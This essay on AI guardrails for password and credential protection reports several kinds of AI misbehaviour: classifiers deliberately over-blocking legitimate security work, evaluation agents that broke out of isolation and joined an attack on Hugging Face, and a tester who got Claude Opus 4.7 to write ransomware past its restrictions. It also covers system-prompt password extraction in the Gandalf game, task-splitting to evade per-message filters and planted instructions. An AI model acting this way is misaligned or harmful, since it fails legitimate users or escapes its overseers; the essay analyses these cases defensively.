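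A rate limit on guesses is an enforceable substitute for "never help anyone learn the PIN", which a check can't enforce under Schneider's result because the rule has no definite moment of violation. With a limit of five attempts, the violation occurs at the sixth. The stranger still learns something from each wrong guess, so the limit doesn't reduce the leak to zero, but it caps the chance of success at five in 10,000.

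That figure holds only if the software counts guesses per account, because a stranger can reset a per-session count by starting a new chat. If the count resets every hour, a program making five guesses an hour could try all 10,000 PINs in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. A limit on each account also does little to protect the company as a whole. Five guesses at each of 10,000 accounts would open about five of them on average, so the company also needs to monitor the total number of failures. People who choose their own PINs often pick obvious ones, which makes all these odds worse.

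Strict limits also let anyone who enters five wrong PINs lock out the real customer. Under Schneider's analysis, "nobody stays locked out for more than an hour" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the hour is up. "Nobody stays locked out forever" is not, because any lockout might still end later. A monitor that can only stop actions cannot keep a lockout from exceeding an hour, so some other part of the software has to unlock the account.

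All of this assumes that guesses pass through the company's software, which a thief with a stolen copy of the hashes can avoid.

### Gandalf and the cost to ordinary users

A login page can count wrong passwords exactly because it recognises each one with certainty. A company that puts a password in an assistant's context can't count attempts to get it as exactly, because it first has to decide which messages are attempts. Ordinary users bear the consequences when it decides wrongly.

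Gandalf, an online game run by the AI security company Lakera, gives some idea of how large the problem is. Players try to make a model reveal a password in its system prompt. They must enter the correct password to reach a harder level, so the researchers know which attacks worked. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised version of the game, which collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in October and November 2024. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, all now long out of date.

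After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One blocked messages or replies containing certain strings. Another used a separate call to the same model to judge whether the player was acting maliciously. The third was a longer, stricter system prompt. The last level combined all three, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it got the password, depending on the model's task. These were skilled players who had already beaten each defence separately, but some could still succeed against the combination because the system contained the password.

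To measure how much the defences interfered with legitimate use, Pfister and colleagues sent the protected models a random sample of 1,000 general chatbot prompts and 60 harmless prompts they had written to resemble attacks. Most of the defences performed far better on the general prompts than on the borderline ones. A check that barely interferes with everyday questions in a test may therefore interfere much more in a service whose users have good reason to ask about passwords. Pfister and colleagues mention IT support as a likely example, and the helpdesk assistant is a service of this kind.

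With the strict system prompt, the model's answers to innocent questions were noticeably shorter than those of the unprotected model, and their content was different. Counting refusals would not reveal this side effect. The milder prompt had a similar but smaller effect. Length is only a rough measure of quality, and some of the shorter answers may have been just as good. Filters outside the model don't have this side effect, since they either block a reply or leave it alone.

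Combining defences helped because they caught different attacks. When the researchers sent the last prompt of each session to all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered every one. But if any one defence can block a message, combining them also blocks more legitimate messages by mistake.

Pfister and colleagues also tried a form of rate limit, which ended a session after a set number of flagged messages. With the combined defence and a limit of three, it stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had caught individually. The limit helps because a persistent attacker usually triggers a filter a few times before finding something that works. It also ended more legitimate sessions, but the size of this effect in real use is uncertain because the researchers had to assemble those sessions from single prompts. A customer who asks three awkwardly worded questions about a forgotten password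 could lose access to the helpdesk without having attempted an attack.

Narrowing the model's job was an easier way to protect the password. Players got through fewer levels on average when the model only summarised text or discussed set topics than when it was a general chatbot. A company could go further and leave the password out of the context. With that change, none of the 279,675 prompts could have revealed it.

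### Reversal without a tool call

A model can sometimes decode a password in its context without a tool call, as it can with short Base64 strings. How much this matters depends on what the model can decode unaided.

Simple codes gave little protection even against older models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on the same 501 texts in nine scrambled forms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly restored 98% of the texts when each letter was moved three places along the alphabet, 92% when the alphabet was reversed and 96% when the texts were in Morse code. GPT-4o restored 66%, 12% and 81% respectively.

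Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on two modern encryption methods, AES and RSA, but only the AES result is informative about encryption. The AES key was random and 128 bits long, so there were 2^128 possible keys. The RSA key was built on 3233 (53 × 61), whereas real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. This made the RSA test a textbook exercise, which the old models failed but current ones would probably pass.

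Models have improved greatly since then. In autumn 2026, people used them to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. The best-known case is an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which the engineer Carter Church solved with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cipher text is about 1,300 signs long and uses 155 different signs, with several for each common letter of the alphabet.

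Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that GPT-6 Astra searched the web and found a historian's partial key, which nobody had connected with this letter. The key gave the meaning of 33 signs and covered about a third of the text. The model then helped build a program that worked out the rest, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026), and the whole process took about six hours of model time. A harness would have registered the web searches, and any programs the model ran, as tool calls. A gate could have blocked them, although the model might have solved an easier cipher without any tool calls.

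Old ciphers are also a poor guide to modern encryption. They preserve patterns of the original language, such as common letters and words, and a solver can tell that a key is right when it produces readable French. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers on the list to last for years because there is too little data. Good modern encryption is designed to leave no such patterns, however much text there is.

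Hashed passwords differ because the attacker has to guess them. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, asked three language models to guess the passwords of 20,000 invented people from details such as names, birthdays and hobbies. The best model, TinyLlama, had the right password among its first ten guesses in 1.34% of cases, while traditional guessing methods reached between 17% and 31%. None of the models' guesses matched a hash. The 1.34% figure ignores capitals and punctuation, but a hash match has to be exact, so the lack of matches shows that the guesses were slightly wrong rather than that hashing adds difficulty. All three models were tiny and old even in 2025, so the study provides almost no evidence of what a leading model could guess now.

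On a Sunday in November 2026, before Anthropic published a paper on cryptography, someone who knew of it posted the hash of its title so that they could later prove they had known it. Someone had reversed the hash by 7:10 the next morning, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Michael Debono, a security researcher, posted a title whose hash matched, and The Block repeated the calculation and got the same result, as reported in its article *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the guess came from AI models, according to a Turkish news report, *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü*.

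The title was 16 words long and would not have been on any list of common passwords, but it was guessable because its subject and style were predictable. A long password built from facts about its owner may have the same weakness. A salt posted beside the title's hash would not have helped, since anyone testing a guess could have included it.

A model would normally have to run a program to test a guess against a hash, and a gate can block that program. A model without tools can still suggest likely passwords, which the user can test elsewhere.

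Decrypting a properly encrypted password without the key would require a new discovery in cryptography, and AI has begun to make such discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric encryption method. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one, but it covers only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and remains impractical, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). A second result, on a proposed signature scheme, was a research project that took about 60 hours of work by several agents and about $100,000 in computing, far more than an assistant uses to answer a helpdesk question.

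On 3 December 2026, after reviewing later results from Anthropic, NIST (2026) said that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". The statement covers only those newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and not all the encryption now in use. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST now plans to retire older methods sooner but has not set new dates.

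The methods due for retirement include RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which help set up secure connections. A password sent over such a connection could be at risk if someone recorded the traffic and decrypted it years later, though the owner may have changed the password by then. Stored hashes and password vaults mainly rely on other methods. Neither company has published the details of the new weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check exactly what they affect.

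For the helpdesk, the practical danger is therefore what the harness puts in the context. Even an encrypted password is unsafe there if its key is there too, since a capable model might decrypt it itself. The harness can leave stored passwords out of its database results, whatever form they are in, but it can't control what users paste in. If someone pastes in a scrambled password and asks the model to unscramble it, the harness can't distinguish one from the person's own old notes from one found on a colleague's desk, because the characters are the same.

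## Who may be allowed to recover a password

Password recovery is dual use, meaning that the same steps can serve either an attack or legitimate work. Since a scrambled password doesn't show whose it is, some guardrails also check who is asking.

### Three people with the same file

Suppose three people each have a copy of a file of 500 salted password hashes from a company's login server, and each asks an AI model to help find the weak passwords. The company's administrator wants to make staff with weak passwords change them. A penetration tester, hired to attack the company's systems and report their weaknesses, wants to know how many accounts an intruder could get into. A thief who copied the file wants to log in as other people.

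All three need the same program, which tests likely passwords against the file and lists the matches. Nothing in the file identifies the person asking. The administrator might explain that this is a yearly audit, but the thief can give the same explanation.

The facts that separate these people lie outside the conversation: who owns the server, whom the owner has authorised, and what each person will do with the results. The company's own software can check ownership and authorisation. In the notation of the helpdesk policy, it could offer the administrator this tool:

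```
audit_passwords():
    require role(user) == security_administrator
    run only on the company's own login database
    return the names of accounts with weak passwords
```

The tool accepts no files, so nobody can use it on another company's hashes. It returns account names but no passwords, because the administrator needs only the names to require new passwords. The company could give the tester the same role until the contract ends. A thief who took over the administrator's account would still learn which accounts to attack first, so the company might require a colleague to approve each audit.

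A company that sells access to a model has a harder time deciding who may recover a password, because its customers upload files from systems it knows nothing about. It can rely only on their text and whatever it has verified about them.

### The argument for verifying users

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that providers should rely on verified facts about the user, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it and why. A system that judges only content will therefore make mistakes wherever it draws the line. For example, it can't help administrators and testers with password hashes without also helping thieves, and refusing everyone fails the legitimate users.

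Existing methods don't verify the user's circumstances. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, removes it for everyone. Trained refusals and separate filters can take those circumstances into account, but only by inferring them from the user's own request. A determined user can also split a harmful task into questions that each look like ordinary study.

Providers then need a source of context that is informative and hard to fake. Wybitul proposes verifying users' identity or institutional affiliation, much as banks verify their customers. A provider would sort outputs into risk categories and release each category only to users with the matching verification. Everyday content would require no verification, advanced cybersecurity content would require confirmation from the user's institution, and the provider would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. Splitting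 a task into smaller requests would help an unverified user less, because the advanced pieces would still require verification.

The claims about content are hard to dispute for the hash file, but the claim about verification is too weak to support the paper's title. A provider can confirm the tester's name, employer and certificates without learning whether the tester's contract covers this file. Such verifications, which Wybitul calls proxies for the real context, can be wrong.

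The scheme also needs a classifier to assign each output to a category. A fast classifier that uses little compute may miss what a stronger model can disguise, and Ball and colleagues' theorem relies on this same imbalance. To avoid it, Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model. Developers would train a small module on one risky subject, with a gate that opens when the model needs that knowledge. Software would check the user's permission whenever the gate opened. Researchers have had some success with similar modules in small models, but this design remains a proposal.

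### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that treat every user alike. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, copying out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, credential attacks | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing cryptographic protocols for research | Block a large fraction |
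| Benign use | Incident response, fixing known flaws | Should allow, but sometimes block |

Credential attacks include brute force, or trying many possible passwords, so they probably include testing guesses against a file of hashes. Anthropic accepts that professionals do such work every day, and that its legitimacy depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It decided to block these requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. Fable 5 therefore wouldn't answer an administrator, a tester or a thief, and would send each request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model with its own safeguards.

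Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones (false positives). It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, because a jailbreak that only just succeeds tends to unlock something in the margin rather than something dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the blocks to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

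On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The incident supports Wybitul's case for verification, because a provider that knows nothing about its users has to block everyone to keep out a particular group.

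Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, which suggests the extra blocking withheld little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

The same doubt applies to password guessing, since free programs have tested guesses against hashes for decades. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives its lowest rating to those that add nothing to an attacker's existing tools. By that measure, a jailbreak that only got Fable 5 to help run one of those programs would hardly matter, although the classifiers treat the request as high-risk. A model that could guess passwords unusually well from facts about their owners would be a more serious concern.

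### The cost to defenders

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Security professionals triggered them far more often. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the safeguards diverted his routine incident response and basic forensic work away from Fable 5. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so at least some of those diversions were mistakes by the company's own standard.

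A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US reported that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's 5% average counts every session in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly, but the practitioner took it to be a false-positive rate and found it too low. The average and the complaints can both be accurate, because most people's sessions have nothing to do with security. If one session in fifty concerned security and the classifiers interrupted all of those, the overall rate would be only 2%.

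*The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, warns that defenders cannot tolerate such interruptions in their core operations and advises them to track how often models refuse. One alternative is an open-weight model, which a security team can download and run without the provider's classifiers. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos on targeted flaw-finding tasks. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that most AI production traffic goes to open-weight models, but this is weak evidence that blocked defenders are switching, because it covers every kind of work and low prices may explain much of it. Talos also considers it unrealistic for most security teams to run a leading model themselves.

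Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. In September, it began letting users search for software flaws, and cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code fell by about 60% per session, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's hacking abilities had grown. In November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, about a sixth of the original blocks remain. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, so the hired tester needs special permission.

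### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic grants that permission through its Cyber Verification Program. Approved users get Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards. The program also loosens the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, it replaced a single level of access with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

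| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
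| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and has public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

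Every organisation must also attest that it has certain security controls. All tiers require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

In simplified form, two separate mechanisms decide whether a request gets through:

```
tier     = account_record(organisation, workspace)
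category = classifier(request)
allow if the tier covers the category
```

The tier is an ordinary account permission, so the wording of a request doesn't affect it. An administrator at the approved organisation assigns it to a role or a workspace (a section of the account with its own members). Some of the conditions are also exact. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

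A trained model estimates the category, and verifying the user's identity doesn't make that estimate more accurate. A tester with the right tier can still be wrongly blocked, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some of these errors. The permission reduces the damage from them by allowing the user more categories.

The three people with the hash file would fare differently under this program. The administrator's company could probably get Defense Access within days, but Anthropic doesn't list password audits under any tier. If Anthropic treats an audit as a credential attack, the company would need Red Team Access, which is for teams that mainly do offensive security work. A small company without such a team might have to hire a testing firm.

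The tester's firm could apply for Red Team Access, which covers only the firm's own systems. To test a client's systems, the firm needs a further approval, usually for a service in which its staff use the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed results. A tester who works alone can get Defense Access at most. The thief would have to submit an identity document, take over an approved account, or already work for an organization that has one.

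### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI has a similar scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels: standard safeguards on GPT-5.5 for everyone, looser ones for verified defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks such as penetration tests. The current version is Daybreak Trusted Access. Its Blue tier covers defensive work and is open to individuals. Only organisations can apply for the Red tier, which covers advanced security assessments.

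The effect of each tier also depends on the model. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, where reducing them requires Red. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval on top of Red. Independent researchers therefore have to wait for looser safeguards on the strongest models, and may never get them.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it and someone switches Daybreak on for the request. The switch is off by default in the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool. This keeps ordinary work under the standard safeguards and limits what an agent can do by accident, though someone who took over an approved user's account could presumably turn it on. Under OpenAI's rules, approved users may test other people's systems with explicit authorisation but may not pass their access on to clients.

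Here too, a model needs training on what to block even when its users have permission. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available with Red, to block particularly risky requests, such as looking for weak points in live systems.

### Objections to relying on identity

The most obvious objection is that a thief who takes over the tester's account also gets the tester's permissions. The November attack on 1Password began with an employee's hijacked account. Anthropic's security requirements make such theft harder but can't rule it out. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

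Verification also requires users to give up some privacy. Besides identity documents, Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse. In a password audit, that data could include the hashes and any recovered passwords, which belong to people who never agreed to have them retained. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. A tester could also avoid the problem by keeping the hashes on the client's computers and asking the model only for help with the method.

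Independent researchers have reason to call the rules unfair, because both companies reserve their most permissive tier for organisations. A skilled person working alone may find as many flaws as a firm, but has no company registration or colleagues to vouch for them. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledged that the company would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but Anthropic both sets the rules and judges the new application.

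Authorised people can misuse their access too, but the security specialist Schneier (2026) gives a reason to trust professionals. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he argues that the long process of acquiring dangerous skills usually instils an ethical code, while AI gives the ability to people who never went through that process. This supports asking for certificates and a record of past work, although these checks don't protect against the rare professional who has the training but ignores the code.

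Helton (2026), who does authorised attack testing, reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that a classifier blocked a question about the settings of a common programming tool while Helton was using Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic approved Helton's application to the program within a few days and said that requests such as writing ransomware would remain off-limits. Helton then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware anyway, and concluded that neither the vetting nor the remaining restriction was robust. The case shows that a provider can verify a user correctly and still fail to hold that user to the agreed limits, although it happened under the old single level of access and so doesn't test the current tiers.

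A verified tester could also upload hashes stolen from a company that never hired a tester. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model's software has no record of which hashes an approval covers. Under a stricter scheme, the client could sign a permission covering one system for a fixed period, much as Ganesan's mandates limit an agent to named services. The software could then fetch the hashes from that system itself and refuse any file the tester supplied. Anthropic can review retained data and withdraw access afterwards, but the tester may already have the passwords by then.

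## Where the checks stop against determined misuse

Withdrawing someone's access stops them only if they still need it. A person who has already read a password, or copied the file that holds it, can carry on without the company's software. So whether guardrails can stop determined misuse, meaning sustained effort by someone who changes methods when blocked, depends mostly on what that person can already reach and whose software they have to use.

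The table sorts misusers of the helpdesk assistant by position.

| Position | Safeguards that hold | Safeguards that don't | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants text the agent will read | Narrow tools, the tool-call gate, checks on where data came from | The model's own resistance, which occasionally fails | Logs of tool calls, revoking the agent's tokens |
| Has an ordinary account | Login identity, permissions, limits per account | System prompts, filters that judge one message at a time | Account monitoring, suspension |
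| Is allowed to decrypt passwords | Limits on amount and purpose, a second person's approval | Identity checks, rules based on job role | Logs, revoking access, changing exposed passwords |
| Administers the guardrail | Restrictions on systems that someone else runs | Every rule the administrator can edit | Two-person approval of changes, logs stored elsewhere |
| Has a copy of the data and their own model | Keys that never left the company's hardware, slow hashing, strong passwords | Gates, filters and access tiers | Changing the passwords |

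People can also move between positions. A stranger who takes over an employee's computer gains whatever that employee could do.

### Strangers and ordinary users

An attacker who can only email the helpdesk is in the weakest position, because the email can do harm only through the agent's tools and replies. If the gate compares every reset address with a protected record, writing a more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker get past it. NVIDIA recommends giving an agent a short-lived token with narrow permissions for each task and revoking it when the task ends. Even if a planted instruction succeeds, the attacker then has little access to use later.

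Models have also become much harder to mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in an internal test, up from 96.23%. That reduces failures from about 38 in 1,000 to about two, but an attacker who can send thousands of emails for almost nothing might still succeed. OpenAI also trained and tested the model with the same family of automated attackers, so an unfamiliar attack could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

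An isolated environment limits the damage when a model is misled or misbehaves on its own, but isolation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's evaluation agents found a way to communicate despite the company's attempt to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

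A person with an ordinary account can talk to the agent directly and keep trying. NVIDIA's testers found that agents regularly accepted a user's unsupported claim to be an administrator. Limiting the agent to the permissions of the person using it prevents a false claim from giving that person more access. The testers also found agents much harder to exploit when they responded only to users on an authorised list.

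With those restrictions, an account holder gains very little by persisting at the helpdesk. The hundredth request for Dana's password reaches the same tools as the first, and a limit of five PIN guesses per account applies no matter how patient the person is.

### Work split across accounts and models

A company that sells access to a model cannot rely on permissions in the same way, because its customers bring their own files and want help with almost anything. It has to judge the requests themselves, but a harmful project can consist of requests that are each harmless on their own.

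*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the problem in logical notation. In slightly simplified form:

`(q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₙ) ⊨ h,   but   qᵢ ⊭ h   for every i`

Each q is one request, h is a harmful purpose, and ⊨ means "achieves". The requests achieve the purpose together, although none does so alone, so a filter that examines each request separately finds nothing to block. The same problem arises if the requests go to several tools or companies, because no single observer sees all of them.

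Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that a provider needs a record of each user's requests over time. It can then block only the users whose requests, taken together, point to misuse. Their early versions of this defence showed promise, but it assumes that each user keeps the same account, and they acknowledge that attackers may change accounts.

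OpenAI adopted monitoring of this kind for a coding model in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model that assigns them to risk categories. OpenAI then adds up the risk for each account. Depending on the pattern, it may warn the user, remove access to advanced cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban the account. People review some high-risk cases. A business that serves many people through one OpenAI account can give each of them an identifier, so that one person's misuse doesn't cut off the rest.

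A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, so OpenAI would want to add up evidence from more than one message before banning someone. On a deliberately difficult test set, which doesn't represent ordinary traffic, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags were correct.

Suppose the monitor flags one in ten of the fragments in a harmful project and one in fifty of an innocent security worker's requests. After 20 requests from one account, the chance of at least one flag is 88% for the misuser (1 − 0.9²⁰) and 33% for the innocent worker (1 − 0.98²⁰). The account's record therefore helps the provider tell the two apart, but acting on the first flag would still punish many innocent people. Waiting for more flags protects them but gives the misuser more time.

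If a user spreads the work over several accounts, the flags may look like isolated mistakes unless the provider can connect the accounts. One advantage of the access tiers is that identity verification makes extra accounts harder to get. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a flag can change the model's answers before the user is banned. Neither measure covers requests to a competitor's model or to one running on the user's own computer.

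An attacker who wants to guess passwords has little reason to split up the task, since free programs can already do the guessing. Splitting matters more for a difficult project, such as finding an unknown flaw in the server that stores the passwords.

### Insiders and the Binance theft

An insider with permission to decrypt passwords passes the identity check with their own credentials, and the key service decrypts what they request, as designed. Any rule that would stop the insider has to limit how many passwords they take or what they do with them.

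In 2025, contractors who handled customer support for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took bribes to expose customers' personal information, according to Mint's *How Safe Are Financial Institutions from Cyber Attacks?* The breach affected tens of thousands of people. Limiting how many records each worker could open would have reduced the number of people affected, although a bribed worker could still have sold the records needed for ordinary support calls. If larger requests require a colleague's approval, the briber has to bribe two people.

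Logs don't prevent the first theft, but they show which passwords need changing. 1Password, for instance, records in the account's usage history every login it releases to an agent. If someone later discovers that the agent misbehaved, they can change those passwords and leave the others alone.

An outsider who takes over an insider's computer gains similar powers without bribing anyone. In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using Binance's own AI as one of their tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

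Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) recounts the events in Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance replaced the engineer's computer and reset the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets. In September, they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second engineer to run a malicious coding test on a work computer.

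On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June and held a token for deploying programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a program and reach the signing service, which authorises transfers from the exchange's wallets.

The attackers apparently never had to read a private key. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that no keys leaked and that Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. This is a very large case of the confused deputy problem. A broker that only hid the keys would have made no difference, because the attackers controlled a program with permission to request signatures.

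The transfers also bypassed the exchange's normal withdrawal process, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, so any limit or review that existed only in that process could not have stopped them. For limits to apply to these transfers, the signing service itself would have had to enforce them, whichever program sent the request.

A short-lived token might also have helped. The attackers found the deployment token nine days before the theft, so a token that expired after each task would have been useless by then. They might have obtained a new one from the computer they controlled, but they would have had to do it without Binance noticing.

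Two-person approval alone might not have stopped the attackers. They controlled computers belonging to two members of the wallet team, so two approvals given on those machines could both have been false. The second approver would have needed a separate device and preferably a job in another team.

Revocation came too late for much of the money. Most of it moved within about 20 minutes, according to the blockchain analysis firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis, cited in KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*. Binance removed the attackers' authorisation from one wallet the next day, but a transaction they had already sent still went through. With help from other companies, Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). A company whose passwords leak has one advantage,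 since it can make a stolen password useless by changing it before anyone uses it.

Commentators disagreed about how much AI mattered. The day after the theft, analysts told The National they had no evidence of its use. Binance's report then listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new element was the use of the victim's own AI and the rest of the attack did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, argued in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* that AI can now find flaws in code far more thoroughly than people could.

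The published account of this theft fits Segal's view better than Zhao's, though Zhao may be right about hacking in general. In that account, the attackers relied mostly on a tampered installer, a fake employer and stolen credentials. The malware in the coding test was new enough that Binance's security software missed it. The attackers could have used AI to write it, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

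HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out that Binance did not say what the internal tool was or how the attackers used it, so its importance is harder to judge. It helped them get from one employee's computer to the wallet team's, which was an essential step, but they might have managed that without it. Either way, an internal assistant should have no more power over colleagues' computers than the employee using it.

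### People who control the guardrail

The helpdesk's administrator can add a decryption tool to the policy, delete the identity check or switch off the gate. No rule in the policy can prevent this, because the administrator can edit the rules. Anderson required that the programs under a reference monitor be unable to alter it, but a person who controls the whole machine can still do so.

A company can divide that control. One team could run the gate while another manages the hardware module that holds the decryption key and enforces its own limit on decryptions. The software that installs a new policy could require a second person's signature. Logs could go to a server where the administrator can add entries but not change or delete them. An administrator who wanted everyone's passwords would then need an accomplice, or would leave a record that a colleague could read.

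Requiring a second approval slows down urgent repairs, so companies often keep an emergency account that skips it. Someone has to check afterwards that each use was a real emergency, or the account becomes the easiest way to get unauthorized access.

A privately owned computer usually has no second team, so the owner runs the harness, writes its rules and controls its logs. A guardrail can still protect the owner from mistakes and planted instructions, but it can do little to protect other people from the owner.

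### Copied data on another computer

The thief with a file of 500 password hashes has even more freedom, since the company's software isn't running on the thief's machine at all. The argument that guardrails cannot hold such a person is short:

1. A check can stop an action only if the action passes through it.
2. A person who runs other software on copied data takes no action that passes through the owner's checks.
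3. The owner's checks therefore cannot stop that person.

The first step is true because a check only controls the program it is built into, so the helpdesk's gate has no effect on a program running elsewhere. The second step is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on the case. It is true of the thief, who needs only the file, a computer and a free password-guessing program.

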